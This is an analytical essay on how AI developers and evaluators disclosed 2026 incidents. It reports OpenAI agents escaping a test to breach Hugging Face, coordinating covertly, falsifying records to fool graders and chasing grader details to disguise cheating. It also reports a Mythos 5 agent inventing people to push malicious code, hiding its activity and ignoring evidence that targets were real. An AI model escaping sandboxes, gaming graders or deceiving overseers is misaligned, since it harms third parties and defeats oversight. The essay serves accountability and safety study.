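A source with a motive can choose the most damaging document without altering it. The signatures on OpenAI's papers made them hard to dismiss as forgeries, but readers could not tell from them whether OpenAI had ever taken anyone's equity. An outdated document can also mislead readers. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions of the Mythos draft that differed only in the model's name, which was "Capybara" in one of them. A reader who saw only that version could have expected a product that Anthropic never launched under that name.

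Three questions help to judge whether a later publication adds anything:

1. **Dates.** When did the company learn of the leak, and is there dated evidence that it was already preparing to publish? Records that an outsider can read are better than the company's recollection. Work that would have taken longer than the time since the leak must have started earlier.
2. **Drafts.** Does an earlier draft, or a standing promise, show that the company meant to publish? If so, what did it add, soften or remove in the final version?
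3. **Overlap.** If the reader crosses out everything in the new document that the leak had already revealed, what is left? The remainder counts for most if it harms the company and somebody outside can check it.

The dates and drafts bear mainly on the company's candour, and the overlap on how much the public has learned.

OpenAI does poorly on all three questions. Its team had noticed the provision about a month before the leak, there is no known draft of a correction, and Altman's statement added little except two claims in the company's favour. The release of former employees did add something, but it was a change of policy, not new information about the past. Meta's first response also added almost nothing to what Reuters already had. Because Meta's rules were confidential, readers had to take its word that it had removed the passages.

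Anthropic does well on its system card, but less well on its account of the leak. It blamed human error and did not publish the details. The developer behind iter.ca worked out much of the rest, and found that old versions of the draft were still readable after Anthropic deleted it. Anthropic answered his report within nine minutes and fixed the problem by the next morning.

A company could try to game the overlap test by publishing the leaked facts among hundreds of pages of harmless results. Readers should therefore look for new facts that would change somebody's decision rather than count pages. They should also check whether the published document leaves out anything important from the leaked one, and the company should explain any such omission.

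## The Hugging Face breach, disclosed first by the victim

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, disclosed a breach of its servers before OpenAI knew that its own AI agents were responsible. The agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped a closed environment and reached the internet during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. They used exposed credentials and software flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers, and copied more credentials, some internal data and private code.

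Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion but could not name the attacker, and OpenAI named itself five days later. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both independent AI safety organisations.

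| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the hacking test |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
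| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first statement |
| 28 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline, and OpenAI updates its statement |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives more details at Black Hat, a security conference |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* noted that the company did not yet know which model the system used.

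OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. On 20 July, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because of the breach, and had found the address of an internal OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, called this exchange his favourite detail.

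OpenAI's statement the next day was reactive, because the victim had already made the breach public and held a clue that would probably have led to OpenAI. But the public did not know who was responsible, and OpenAI disclosed its role about a day after discovering it. OpenAI deserves some credit for that speed, and its admission is very credible because it was so damaging.

### What OpenAI knew before 16 July

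OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem for seven weeks before Hugging Face spoke. In its technical report, OpenAI describes three warnings:

1. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board. Agents had started leaving notes for one another on an internal server that was meant only to supply software packages. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
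2. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to the same hacking test that later led to the breach, and found agents using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
3. On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and reported the flaw to the software's maker the next day. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

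These warnings showed that OpenAI's agents were breaking out of their test environment, although OpenAI could not have learned from them about the attack on Hugging Face, which had not happened yet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

It is hard to give a single date for when OpenAI knew, because different people there knew different things. The responders had identified the message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it or understand why it mattered.

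OpenAI also missed a chance on 17 July. Hugging Face had just described an attack by an AI agent, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI's own agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI asked only whether the breach had affected its data, and its account of those days does not describe any check on whether its own agents were the attackers.

In an earlier episode, on 26 May, agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. It dates the agents' actions to the minute but does not say when it discovered them, so readers cannot tell whether it could have warned Hugging Face in May.

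### Failing to notice and failing to tell

Failing to detect an incident and failing to disclose it call for different remedies. For the attack itself, the evidence mostly points to a failure of detection. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's next alert came on 19 July. Once OpenAI found the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public the day after. OpenAI also claims that the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim reflects well on the new monitoring, but it is also an admission that the earlier monitoring was inadequate.

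The failure over the 27 June alert was different because the monitoring worked but staff misjudged what it showed. A duty to publish would not have helped much then either, since someone with the authority to stop the test needed to recognise the danger. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

There is a weaker case that OpenAI also failed to disclose. By 21 July it had records of the June alert and the July takeover of its package server, but its first statement mentioned neither. Its investigators may not have connected these events to the breach yet, and OpenAI called its findings preliminary. It also disclosed both events itself five weeks later. The omission therefore suggests a selective first statement more than an intent to hide the warnings permanently.

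All of this depends on OpenAI having learned of its role only on 20 July. The date comes from OpenAI, but Hugging Face took part in the exchange and could contradict it. OpenAI's request to cancel credentials that Hugging Face had already cancelled also suggests that OpenAI hadn't known. The outside investigators did not check the date, because OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their remit.

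### The first statement and what came later

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) correctly reported the most important fact, that its models had broken into Hugging Face during one of its own tests, with some safeguards switched off. The statement prompted Anthropic to search its own logs.

OpenAI's statement was misleading about how the company had found out. After describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its "security team discovered this anomalous activity internally", which readers could reasonably have taken to mean that OpenAI had caught the attack. According to the August report, the alert concerned separate actions against OpenAI's own systems, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI's own staff found the stolen credentials, but only Hugging Face could tell them that the credentials came from the breach.

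OpenAI also called its test environment "highly isolated" without mentioning that agents had got out of it before. It described one of the models as "pre-release", which suggested an upcoming product, but explained a week later that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

OpenAI made that correction in a dated update above the original text. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, but that changing the claims silently would have been. That seems right, because anyone can still compare the July wording with the correction. Readers often cannot make that comparison when developers silently revise their safety frameworks.

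Hugging Face gave the first detailed account. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company as saying it recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. When Hugging Face published its timeline on 28 July, Willison (2026) wrote in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that people were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how the agents had escaped.

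The table lists the main facts missing from OpenAI's statement of 21 July.

| Fact | Who supplied it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A step-by-step reconstruction of about 17,600 of the agents' actions | Hugging Face | 28 July |
| The agents had also used four accounts on four other services | OpenAI | 28 July |
| Agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board | OpenAI, at Black Hat | 5 August |
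| About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues | 26 August |
| Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records examined | Wijk and colleagues | 26 August |
| Staff had decided on 27 June not to stop the test | OpenAI | 26 August |

The breach is unusually well documented because no single company controlled all the evidence. Hugging Face could reconstruct the break-in from its own side, and the outside investigators could study how the agents worked together. But only OpenAI has given a public account of what its staff knew, and what they knew matters most for judging the company.

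### What the investigators could see

OpenAI chose the investigators. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to do the analysis. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

OpenAI also set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first warning in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

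OpenAI provided more data as the investigators found gaps. It first gave them about 80 transcripts, the step-by-step records of what individual agents did and wrote, and then about 200 more. On their second visit, the investigators looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The final collection of about 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

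The extra visits changed the findings, because the investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified records. If 7% of the earlier 285 transcripts were also affected, about 20 of them already contained false entries that nobody had noticed. So the investigators needed more time as well as more data. If OpenAI had kept to the two days it first planned, the public might have read that the agents tried to tamper with their records but not that they had succeeded.

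| Subject | Access the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Agents' actions and written reasoning | About 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI attested were unredacted |
| Messages between agents | More than 70,000 messages and files from the main board |
| OpenAI's staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| The model mainly responsible | None, since OpenAI had locked it away |
| OpenAI's internal systems | Copies of data on request, but no direct access |
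| Training, safeguards and OpenAI's response | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators could not read so many long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the attacking agents also ran on, to search and summarise them. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model made mistakes they did not catch for some time, and that they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their counts are therefore less certain than counts from a smaller incident that people could check by hand.

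*Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed by Miles Brundage and colleagues in January 2026, sets out four levels of assurance that could be used to grade this access. The lowest is a short audit of a particular system, in which auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and examine the whole company. The highest is continuous checking that could detect deception by the company.

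The METR and Redwood investigation seems closest to the lowest level. It was short, it covered one incident, and OpenAI supplied the data. It was better than that level suggests in one respect, because the investigators tested whether the data were complete. To reach the second level, they would probably have needed to examine OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the warnings.

The investigation also fell short of METR's standard. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to a model's training and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI did not cover the training or the planned fixes.

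### Who controlled the text

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. In return, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work and state at the top whether OpenAI had made any unacknowledged removals that were important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not. A private version of the report quoted the agents' original reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest.

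OpenAI sent comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to some of them. They could not publish until OpenAI finished these reviews, so OpenAI could have delayed publication. There is little sign that it did, since the last review took three days and the report came out two days later.

The investigators also admitted that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. The specific findings are therefore more trustworthy than the tone, which may be gentler than if the investigators had not needed OpenAI's cooperation again. The unfavourable findings deserve extra confidence because they remained in the report after OpenAI reviewed it.

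### Where the two reports differ

OpenAI had seen drafts of the investigators' report before it published its own, so it could take their findings into account. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no opportunity to respond to its claims.

OpenAI's report says the agents attacked Hugging Face because they were looking for the answers to their test. Hugging Face reached a similar view in its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), but presented it as an inference.

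Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any of their tasks. The agents wrongly expected an automated grader to check how they had got their answers. This gave them a reason to look for information about the grader, and the investigators concluded that finding it was the main purpose of the attack.

The investigators' explanation is probably better, because it accounts for why agents that could already produce the answers kept going. It is also less comfortable for OpenAI, because it means the agents were trying to learn how to make cheating look legitimate, not just looking up answers, which is a familiar kind of cheating by AI models.

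The reports also seem to conflict over the agents' attempts to cover their tracks. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent made a command appear to return a false result. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, or if OpenAI means only that no agent altered a record afterwards.

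Both sides agree that the agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders rather than people. The falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. This limits what anyone can prove from the transcripts, because the agents had learned to alter some of what went into them.

A smaller disagreement concerns the hacking test. OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of its 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. The figures may differ because a model can sometimes get the right answer in an unintended way. Both reports conclude that tasks with no legitimate solution pushed agents towards cheating, so the answer to OpenAI's added question was yes. This only partly excuses OpenAI,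 because it chose the test and decided how long the agents could keep trying.

### A limited and voluntary investigation

Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. They wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Some thought the law should require such investigations after serious incidents if companies would not agree to them.

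The criticism is strongest on scope. The investigators greatly improved the evidence about what the agents did, but added almost nothing about when OpenAI's managers learned of the problem, why the staff let the test continue on 27 June, or whether the company's new safeguards are adequate. Publishing the outside report together with OpenAI's document is no reason for readers to be more confident in OpenAI's answers to those questions.

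Wijk and colleagues answer that bringing outsiders in early is very valuable and that doing so sets a strong precedent. OpenAI let them in during its own investigation and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. Stricter demands might have led it to invite nobody. The public would then have had to rely on OpenAI for the number of agents involved, and might never have learned about the falsified records.

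OpenAI deserves credit for inviting outsiders to investigate, but its invitation is not a good reason to rely on developers to do the same in future. Hugging Face had already made this breach public, so OpenAI needed outsiders to support its account. A developer has much less reason to invite an investigation of an incident that only it knows about, and OpenAI later found other incidents that it had to decide how to disclose.

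Developers could agree on the terms of an investigation before an incident happens, when they do not yet know which questions will embarrass them. They could let investigators examine their response to the incident and limit redactions to security details, personal data and genuine trade secrets. In this case, even a slightly wider scope would have helped by letting investigators ask for the on-call team's messages from 27 June, which would show what the staff knew when they let the test continue.

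## One testing error, four developers and four routes to disclosure

The Hugging Face breach involved a single developer, so we can't tell from it how another company would have handled the same problem. A set of break-ins in 2026 allows a closer comparison. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' systems while the same contractor, an Israeli startup called Irregular, was testing their hacking ability. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular has since confirmed that the four companies' breaches were part of one issue. All four companies apparently knew by the end of July. Three of them had published by 5 August, but Google said nothing in public until 18 September.

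The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment open to the internet. In one scenario, the made-up company had the same name as a real website. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called keeping models offline a matter of "basic control measures".

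### The four disclosures side by side

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident date | From April (a January case emerged later) | May, according to Constantin | May, according to Constantin | May |
| Knowledge date | 24 July | 29 July | Late July | Late July |
| Notification | Told Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July | Affected parties knew by 4 August | Unclear | Told the three companies and the authorities, dates not given |
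| Publication | 30 July | 4 August | 5 August | 18 September |
| Trigger | OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face | Irregular's notice, and a government report due the same day | Probably the other companies' disclosures | A Wall Street Journal report |
| Details given | Models, number of runs, method and effects of each break-in | Method of one break-in, but not the model or the date | A model had hacked a real outside service | Method of three break-ins, but not the model version or the victims |

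Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days from learning of the problem to publishing it, while Google took about seven weeks. Anthropic published first because it had learned of the problem first, by searching its own records. It therefore deserves more credit than OpenAI for searching, but not for speed.

Constantin places all the incidents in May, but Anthropic dated its earliest ones to April and later found another from January. Anthropic has the records of its own tests, so its dates for its own models are probably right. If so, the environment was open to the internet for at least four months, and according to Anthropic, neither company noticed until late July.

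### Who told whom

Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July, which sounds as if Anthropic learned of the problem from Irregular, but Anthropic says that it alerted Irregular.

The dates allow both statements to be true. Anthropic started its search on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It told Irregular on Monday 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular notified it on 29 July, two days later. Anthropic's message probably led Irregular to check its other clients' tests and then tell OpenAI, Meta and Google. In that case, "the relevant developers" would mean those three, although Irregular may also have passed further findings back to Anthropic.

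Anthropic wrote that it had conducted its review in collaboration with Irregular, but it had identified the incidents three days before telling Irregular about them. The collaboration presumably began after that.

If this sequence is right, Google learned of its May break-ins because Anthropic, a competitor, had searched its own logs and told their shared supplier. Anthropic's private notice was enough to warn the other developers, but the public still depended on each developer choosing to publish.

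Only Irregular knew about all four developers, and it might have owed its clients confidentiality. As a result, the public heard about what looked like several unrelated escapes. Constantin points out that people would see four companies losing control of four models as a problem with the models' abilities, but one faulty test environment as a problem with managing suppliers. A joint statement in early August could have cleared this up. OpenAI's post of 4 August gave a hint by mentioning that Irregular had told the company about related incidents at other labs, but it didn't name the labs.

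### What each route says about the company

Anthropic's disclosure was proactive, though another company's disclosure had prompted it. It was also the most detailed of the four. Anthropic reported that one model had reached several hundred rows of a real company's data, and that 15 outside systems had run a malicious software package that another model had uploaded.

An outsider has independently confirmed part of this. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, a reporter's newsletter, describes how a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents identified the package, apparently in early August. The person posted the finding on 6 September, and it proved correct. If Anthropic had stayed silent, somebody might still have found the package, but would have found it harder to connect it to a Claude model.

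OpenAI's post of 4 August covered two separate matters that deserve different credit. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had told OpenAI about incidents in AISI's tests, and AISI published its report the same day as OpenAI's post. OpenAI's account of those incidents was therefore reactive. Its account of the Irregular break-in was probably proactive, since nobody had publicly connected OpenAI with it. But Anthropic had already named Irregular, so reporters had an obvious reason to ask which other developers used it. There is no way to tell whether OpenAI would have published as quickly if it had not also needed to answer AISI's report.

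OpenAI was also much less specific than Anthropic. It described a model that exploited a basic weakness in a real website and then operated the site using credentials it had found. It didn't name the model or give the number of test runs. OpenAI reported that Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but Irregular's audit wasn't finished.

Meta published a day after OpenAI. Two of Irregular's clients had already admitted to similar break-ins, so a third admission was probably less damaging. Staying silent had also become riskier, since reporters were now looking at Irregular's clients. Even a company that was merely prudent would have published at that point, so Meta's disclosure is weak evidence that it is usually candid.

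### Google's reasons for not publishing

According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the Wall Street Journal that it had stayed silent partly because the break-ins had not harmed the three companies. Google also said it did not regard the incidents as misalignment, because Gemini had stopped each time it realised that it had entered a real system.

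This argument has some merit. By 5 August the public knew about the faulty test environment, and by 7 August Irregular had reportedly cut off internet access for the models it tests. If Google had already warned the affected companies, an announcement would have protected hardly anyone. A company that publishes every minor event might also make the serious ones harder to notice.

However, the claim of no harm rests on Google's judgement. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that the model guessed a password to enter one company's service and used credentials it found in public repositories to enter other systems. Google has not named the companies, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they were harmed. Wei and Heim's definition of an incident includes events that could have caused harm, so guessing a password to enter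 another company's systems qualifies even if the intruder then leaves.

Anthropic's later work casts doubt on Google's other reason. One of Anthropic's three models had also stopped when it concluded that its target was real, and in July the company cited this as an encouraging sign. When its researchers later reran the model from points in the record of that test, it kept attacking in most of the reruns, and Anthropic concluded that the original stop might have been luck. Gemini stopped in all three of its incidents, which is better evidence than a single case. But it had already broken in each time, and as far as is known Google hasn't published the records or any reruns.

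According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Under that standard, Google's break-ins might not have needed a deep investigation, but they would belong in the log. A brief public entry needn't have named the victims. METR had already published a report in May on 44 cases of misbehaving agents, using confidential information from Google and three other developers.

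If Gemini really behaved better than its competitors' models in the same faulty environment, Google had good news to share, and the theory of voluntary disclosure predicts that it would publish. Google may have expected readers to remember only that its model had hacked three companies, which is roughly what the September headlines said. It may also have been less sure of the favourable interpretation than it later sounded.

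The lack of harm is a decent reason not to rush to publish, but a poor reason to stay silent for seven weeks while three competitors reported the same fault. Google explained its threshold for disclosure only after a newspaper had the story. Until then, readers could not know that Google stayed silent about incidents it considered minor.

### Why the comparison is not quite an experiment

The order in which the developers published may reflect who heard first and who felt most exposed, as well as who was most open. Every developer after Anthropic could see how the public had reacted to the previous disclosure, and Anthropic was itself following OpenAI, whose admission about Hugging Face had come after the victim's own report. A proper experiment would have given each developer the same news without revealing what the others had done.

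The incidents also differed in severity. One Anthropic model took credentials and customer data, another uploaded the malicious package, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into one. Google reported three quick entries and three stops. A company with milder incidents has less to disclose, so Google's silence might not predict how it would treat a serious breach. But most of what outsiders know about severity comes from the developers, and a company that wants to stay quiet has a reason to judge its incident mild.

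It isn't clear how many victims there were. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each described a made-up target that happened to share its name with a real organisation. None of them named that organisation, so their models may have attacked one company or as many as three.

One decision per developer is also too little evidence to rank them by general openness. The comparison does support a narrower point about Google, which published only after the press did. It had learned of similar facts at about the same time as OpenAI and Meta, and it could have followed their example with little extra effort.

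### A government evaluator that published its own findings

AISI's report of 4 August covered separate tests that did not involve Irregular. It shows what can happen when an evaluator doesn't depend on the developer to make the findings public.

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. It stopped the tests within about an hour and found that agents had been acting against real people and organisations since 25 July. In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI published its *Incident Report* a week after the discovery.

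AISI named both developers and reported 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the 122 tests it had run on seven models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Readers can use these shares to compare the two models within AISI's test, which they can't do from any of the four developers' accounts of the Irregular incidents. The shares don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, because AISI deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. They also can't be compared with Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs, because AISI counted lesser actions too and tested a much harder scenario.

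AISI had designed the test, so it had its own interests to protect. It admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of open internet access quickly enough as models improved, that it had no live monitoring of the tests, and that it had set up some tasks wrongly, which made them seem impossible to solve within the rules. These admissions make a public body look careless, so they are disclosures against interest. AISI also needs developers to give it early access to their models, which might tempt it to soften its findings about them, but there is little sign that it did so in August.

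Before publishing, AISI also alerted GitHub, the code-sharing platform where most of the activity took place, and worked with it to inform the users the agent had contacted. OpenAI got one day's notice, which left it little time to prepare a competing account. OpenAI's account matched AISI's on the number of actions and added details, such as one model's reuse of a credential that another company's agent had left in public.

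Irregular and AISI both discovered problems involving several developers in late July. AISI told the public within a week, while Irregular confirmed the full list of its affected clients only in September. The difference probably has more to do with who they work for than with honesty, since developers are Irregular's clients and AISI is part of the government.

### The October reviews of the same events

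On 23 October, Anthropic published a long study of the AISI episode, and AISI published a further report the same day. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* calls this a joint review, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes AISI's report as independent.

Both reports made the model look worse than AISI had in August, when AISI could not yet tell to what extent the agent had believed its targets were fictional. AISI now found that Mythos 5 often continued even after the testers told it that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model would acknowledge that it might cause harm and then proceed. Kumari reports that Anthropic reran the model from just before the attack, and it began the attack in 83% of reruns, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

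Anthropic also tried to interrupt the attack after it had begun. The model stopped on its own in only 2% of reruns, and in 5% when researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the fake identities as severe dishonesty of a kind it had never seen in its internal tests.

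Anthropic's study was reactive, since AISI had exposed the incident eleven weeks earlier, but it contained new facts that harmed the company. The admission that Anthropic's own tests had never shown this behaviour is particularly useful, because it helps readers judge how much weight to give the fact that an earlier Claude system card doesn't mention a problem.

The two organisations agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree over whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Customers can expect the improvement to carry over to real use only if it came from training. A developer would obviously prefer that explanation, so it helps that a second organisation published its own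 view.

### The incident that the fastest disclosure missed

Anthropic's statement of 30 July was the earliest and fullest of the four, but incomplete. On 9 September the company reported a fourth break-in, which an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model had carried out in January. Muncaster (2026) explains in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that the model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and repeatedly tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the session going. The model eventually broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's private information.

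Anthropic blames the omission partly on haste. It had a great many test records and wanted to publish quickly, so it used an AI agent to search for the relevant ones. The agent missed a batch of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch, which contained the fourth incident, in August while collecting records to share with METR.

This explanation is plausible, since only a week passed between the start of the search and publication. But haste does not explain everything, because Anthropic would have needed automated search for so many records however long it took. It apparently did not check that the search had gathered all the relevant tests, whereas METR and Redwood's investigators made a similar check at OpenAI.

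Anthropic could have published just as quickly while saying it had not yet confirmed that its search was complete. It did write that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update the post. But a reader who saw that it had searched 141,006 runs could reasonably have assumed that these included every test in which the problem might have occurred. A precise count of the records searched is reassuring only if the company also explains how it chose them.

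Anthropic's next search covered about 481 million records, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The company scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used Claude to review the 9.2 million records with such signs. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but small test of the search. If the search catches a share r of all such incidents, and each is equally easy to catch, the chance that it finds all four is r⁴. A search that catches 80% of incidents would find all four about 41% of the time, so the search could still be missing one incident in five. It is unlikely to be missing half, because a search that poor would find all four only about 6% of the time. The same contractor built the tests that produced all four incidents, so the search may be worse at finding other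 kinds.

Anthropic also tested several automated monitors on the July incidents and found that those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because that reasoning led them to conclude that everything was simulated. The wider search did find that incident again, so it doesn't fully share this weakness. The finding is still a reason for caution, because readers have to rely on Claude's review of Claude for the claim that there was nothing else.

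The miss should lower readers' confidence in Anthropic's first search more than in its candour. The company reported the January incident even though few outsiders could have found it. Anthropic says only that it discovered the overlooked records in August, so the delay before publication may have been anywhere from about a week to more than five weeks.

### From operational failure to faulty reasoning

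In the September post, Anthropic also withdrew much of its explanation of the earlier incidents. In July it had judged them closer to an operational failure than to a model failure, because the models had acted on a false belief that everything they reached was simulated. It had based this on the models' own written reasoning. In September it wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims" on that evidence alone.

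The company now describes two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

Most of the support for this comes from experiments on Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the malicious package. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the evidence but hardly ever did so during the task.

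The researchers then reran the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model mentioned the possibility more often but acted in much the same way. It abandoned its original way of uploading the package only when told outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet. In another experiment, a reminder of which systems were off limits made the model stop in 90% of reruns when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. With no reminder, the model never stopped.

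The July statement's admissions about the break-ins have held up, apart from the missing incident, but its favourable explanation of the cause lasted only six weeks. Something similar happened with the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic publicly corrected itself both times, which many companies would not have done. Still, readers in July would have been wise to accept the facts and wait for better evidence about the cause.

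In its September post, Anthropic reported that Claude had never tried to hide its actions in these four incidents and had never coordinated with other agents. That may well be accurate, but AISI had already reported in August that Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and left messages offering to work with other agents. Anthropic said its post didn't cover the AISI episode, so it did not conceal the difference. Still, a customer who read only the September post would have formed too favourable a view of the model.

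Anthropic also reported that in a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. It warned that the newer models took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence of how they would treat a real target.

### The METR agreement and the model AISI did not get

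In its September post, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents. The written terms are much better than those METR and Redwood had at OpenAI. METR can look at records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can have as much time as it thinks necessary, but an extension requires both parties' consent, so METR is relying on Anthropic to keep that promise.

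The day before, the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic withheld its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI's pre-release testing. According to Muncaster, the MP Liam Byrne wrote that this raised "serious questions". Muncaster also pointed out how close together the two announcements were.

The newspaper report is unlikely to have caused the METR agreement. Anthropic had mentioned its talks with METR on 30 July and had found the fourth incident while gathering records for METR in August. At most, the report might have affected the date of the announcement.

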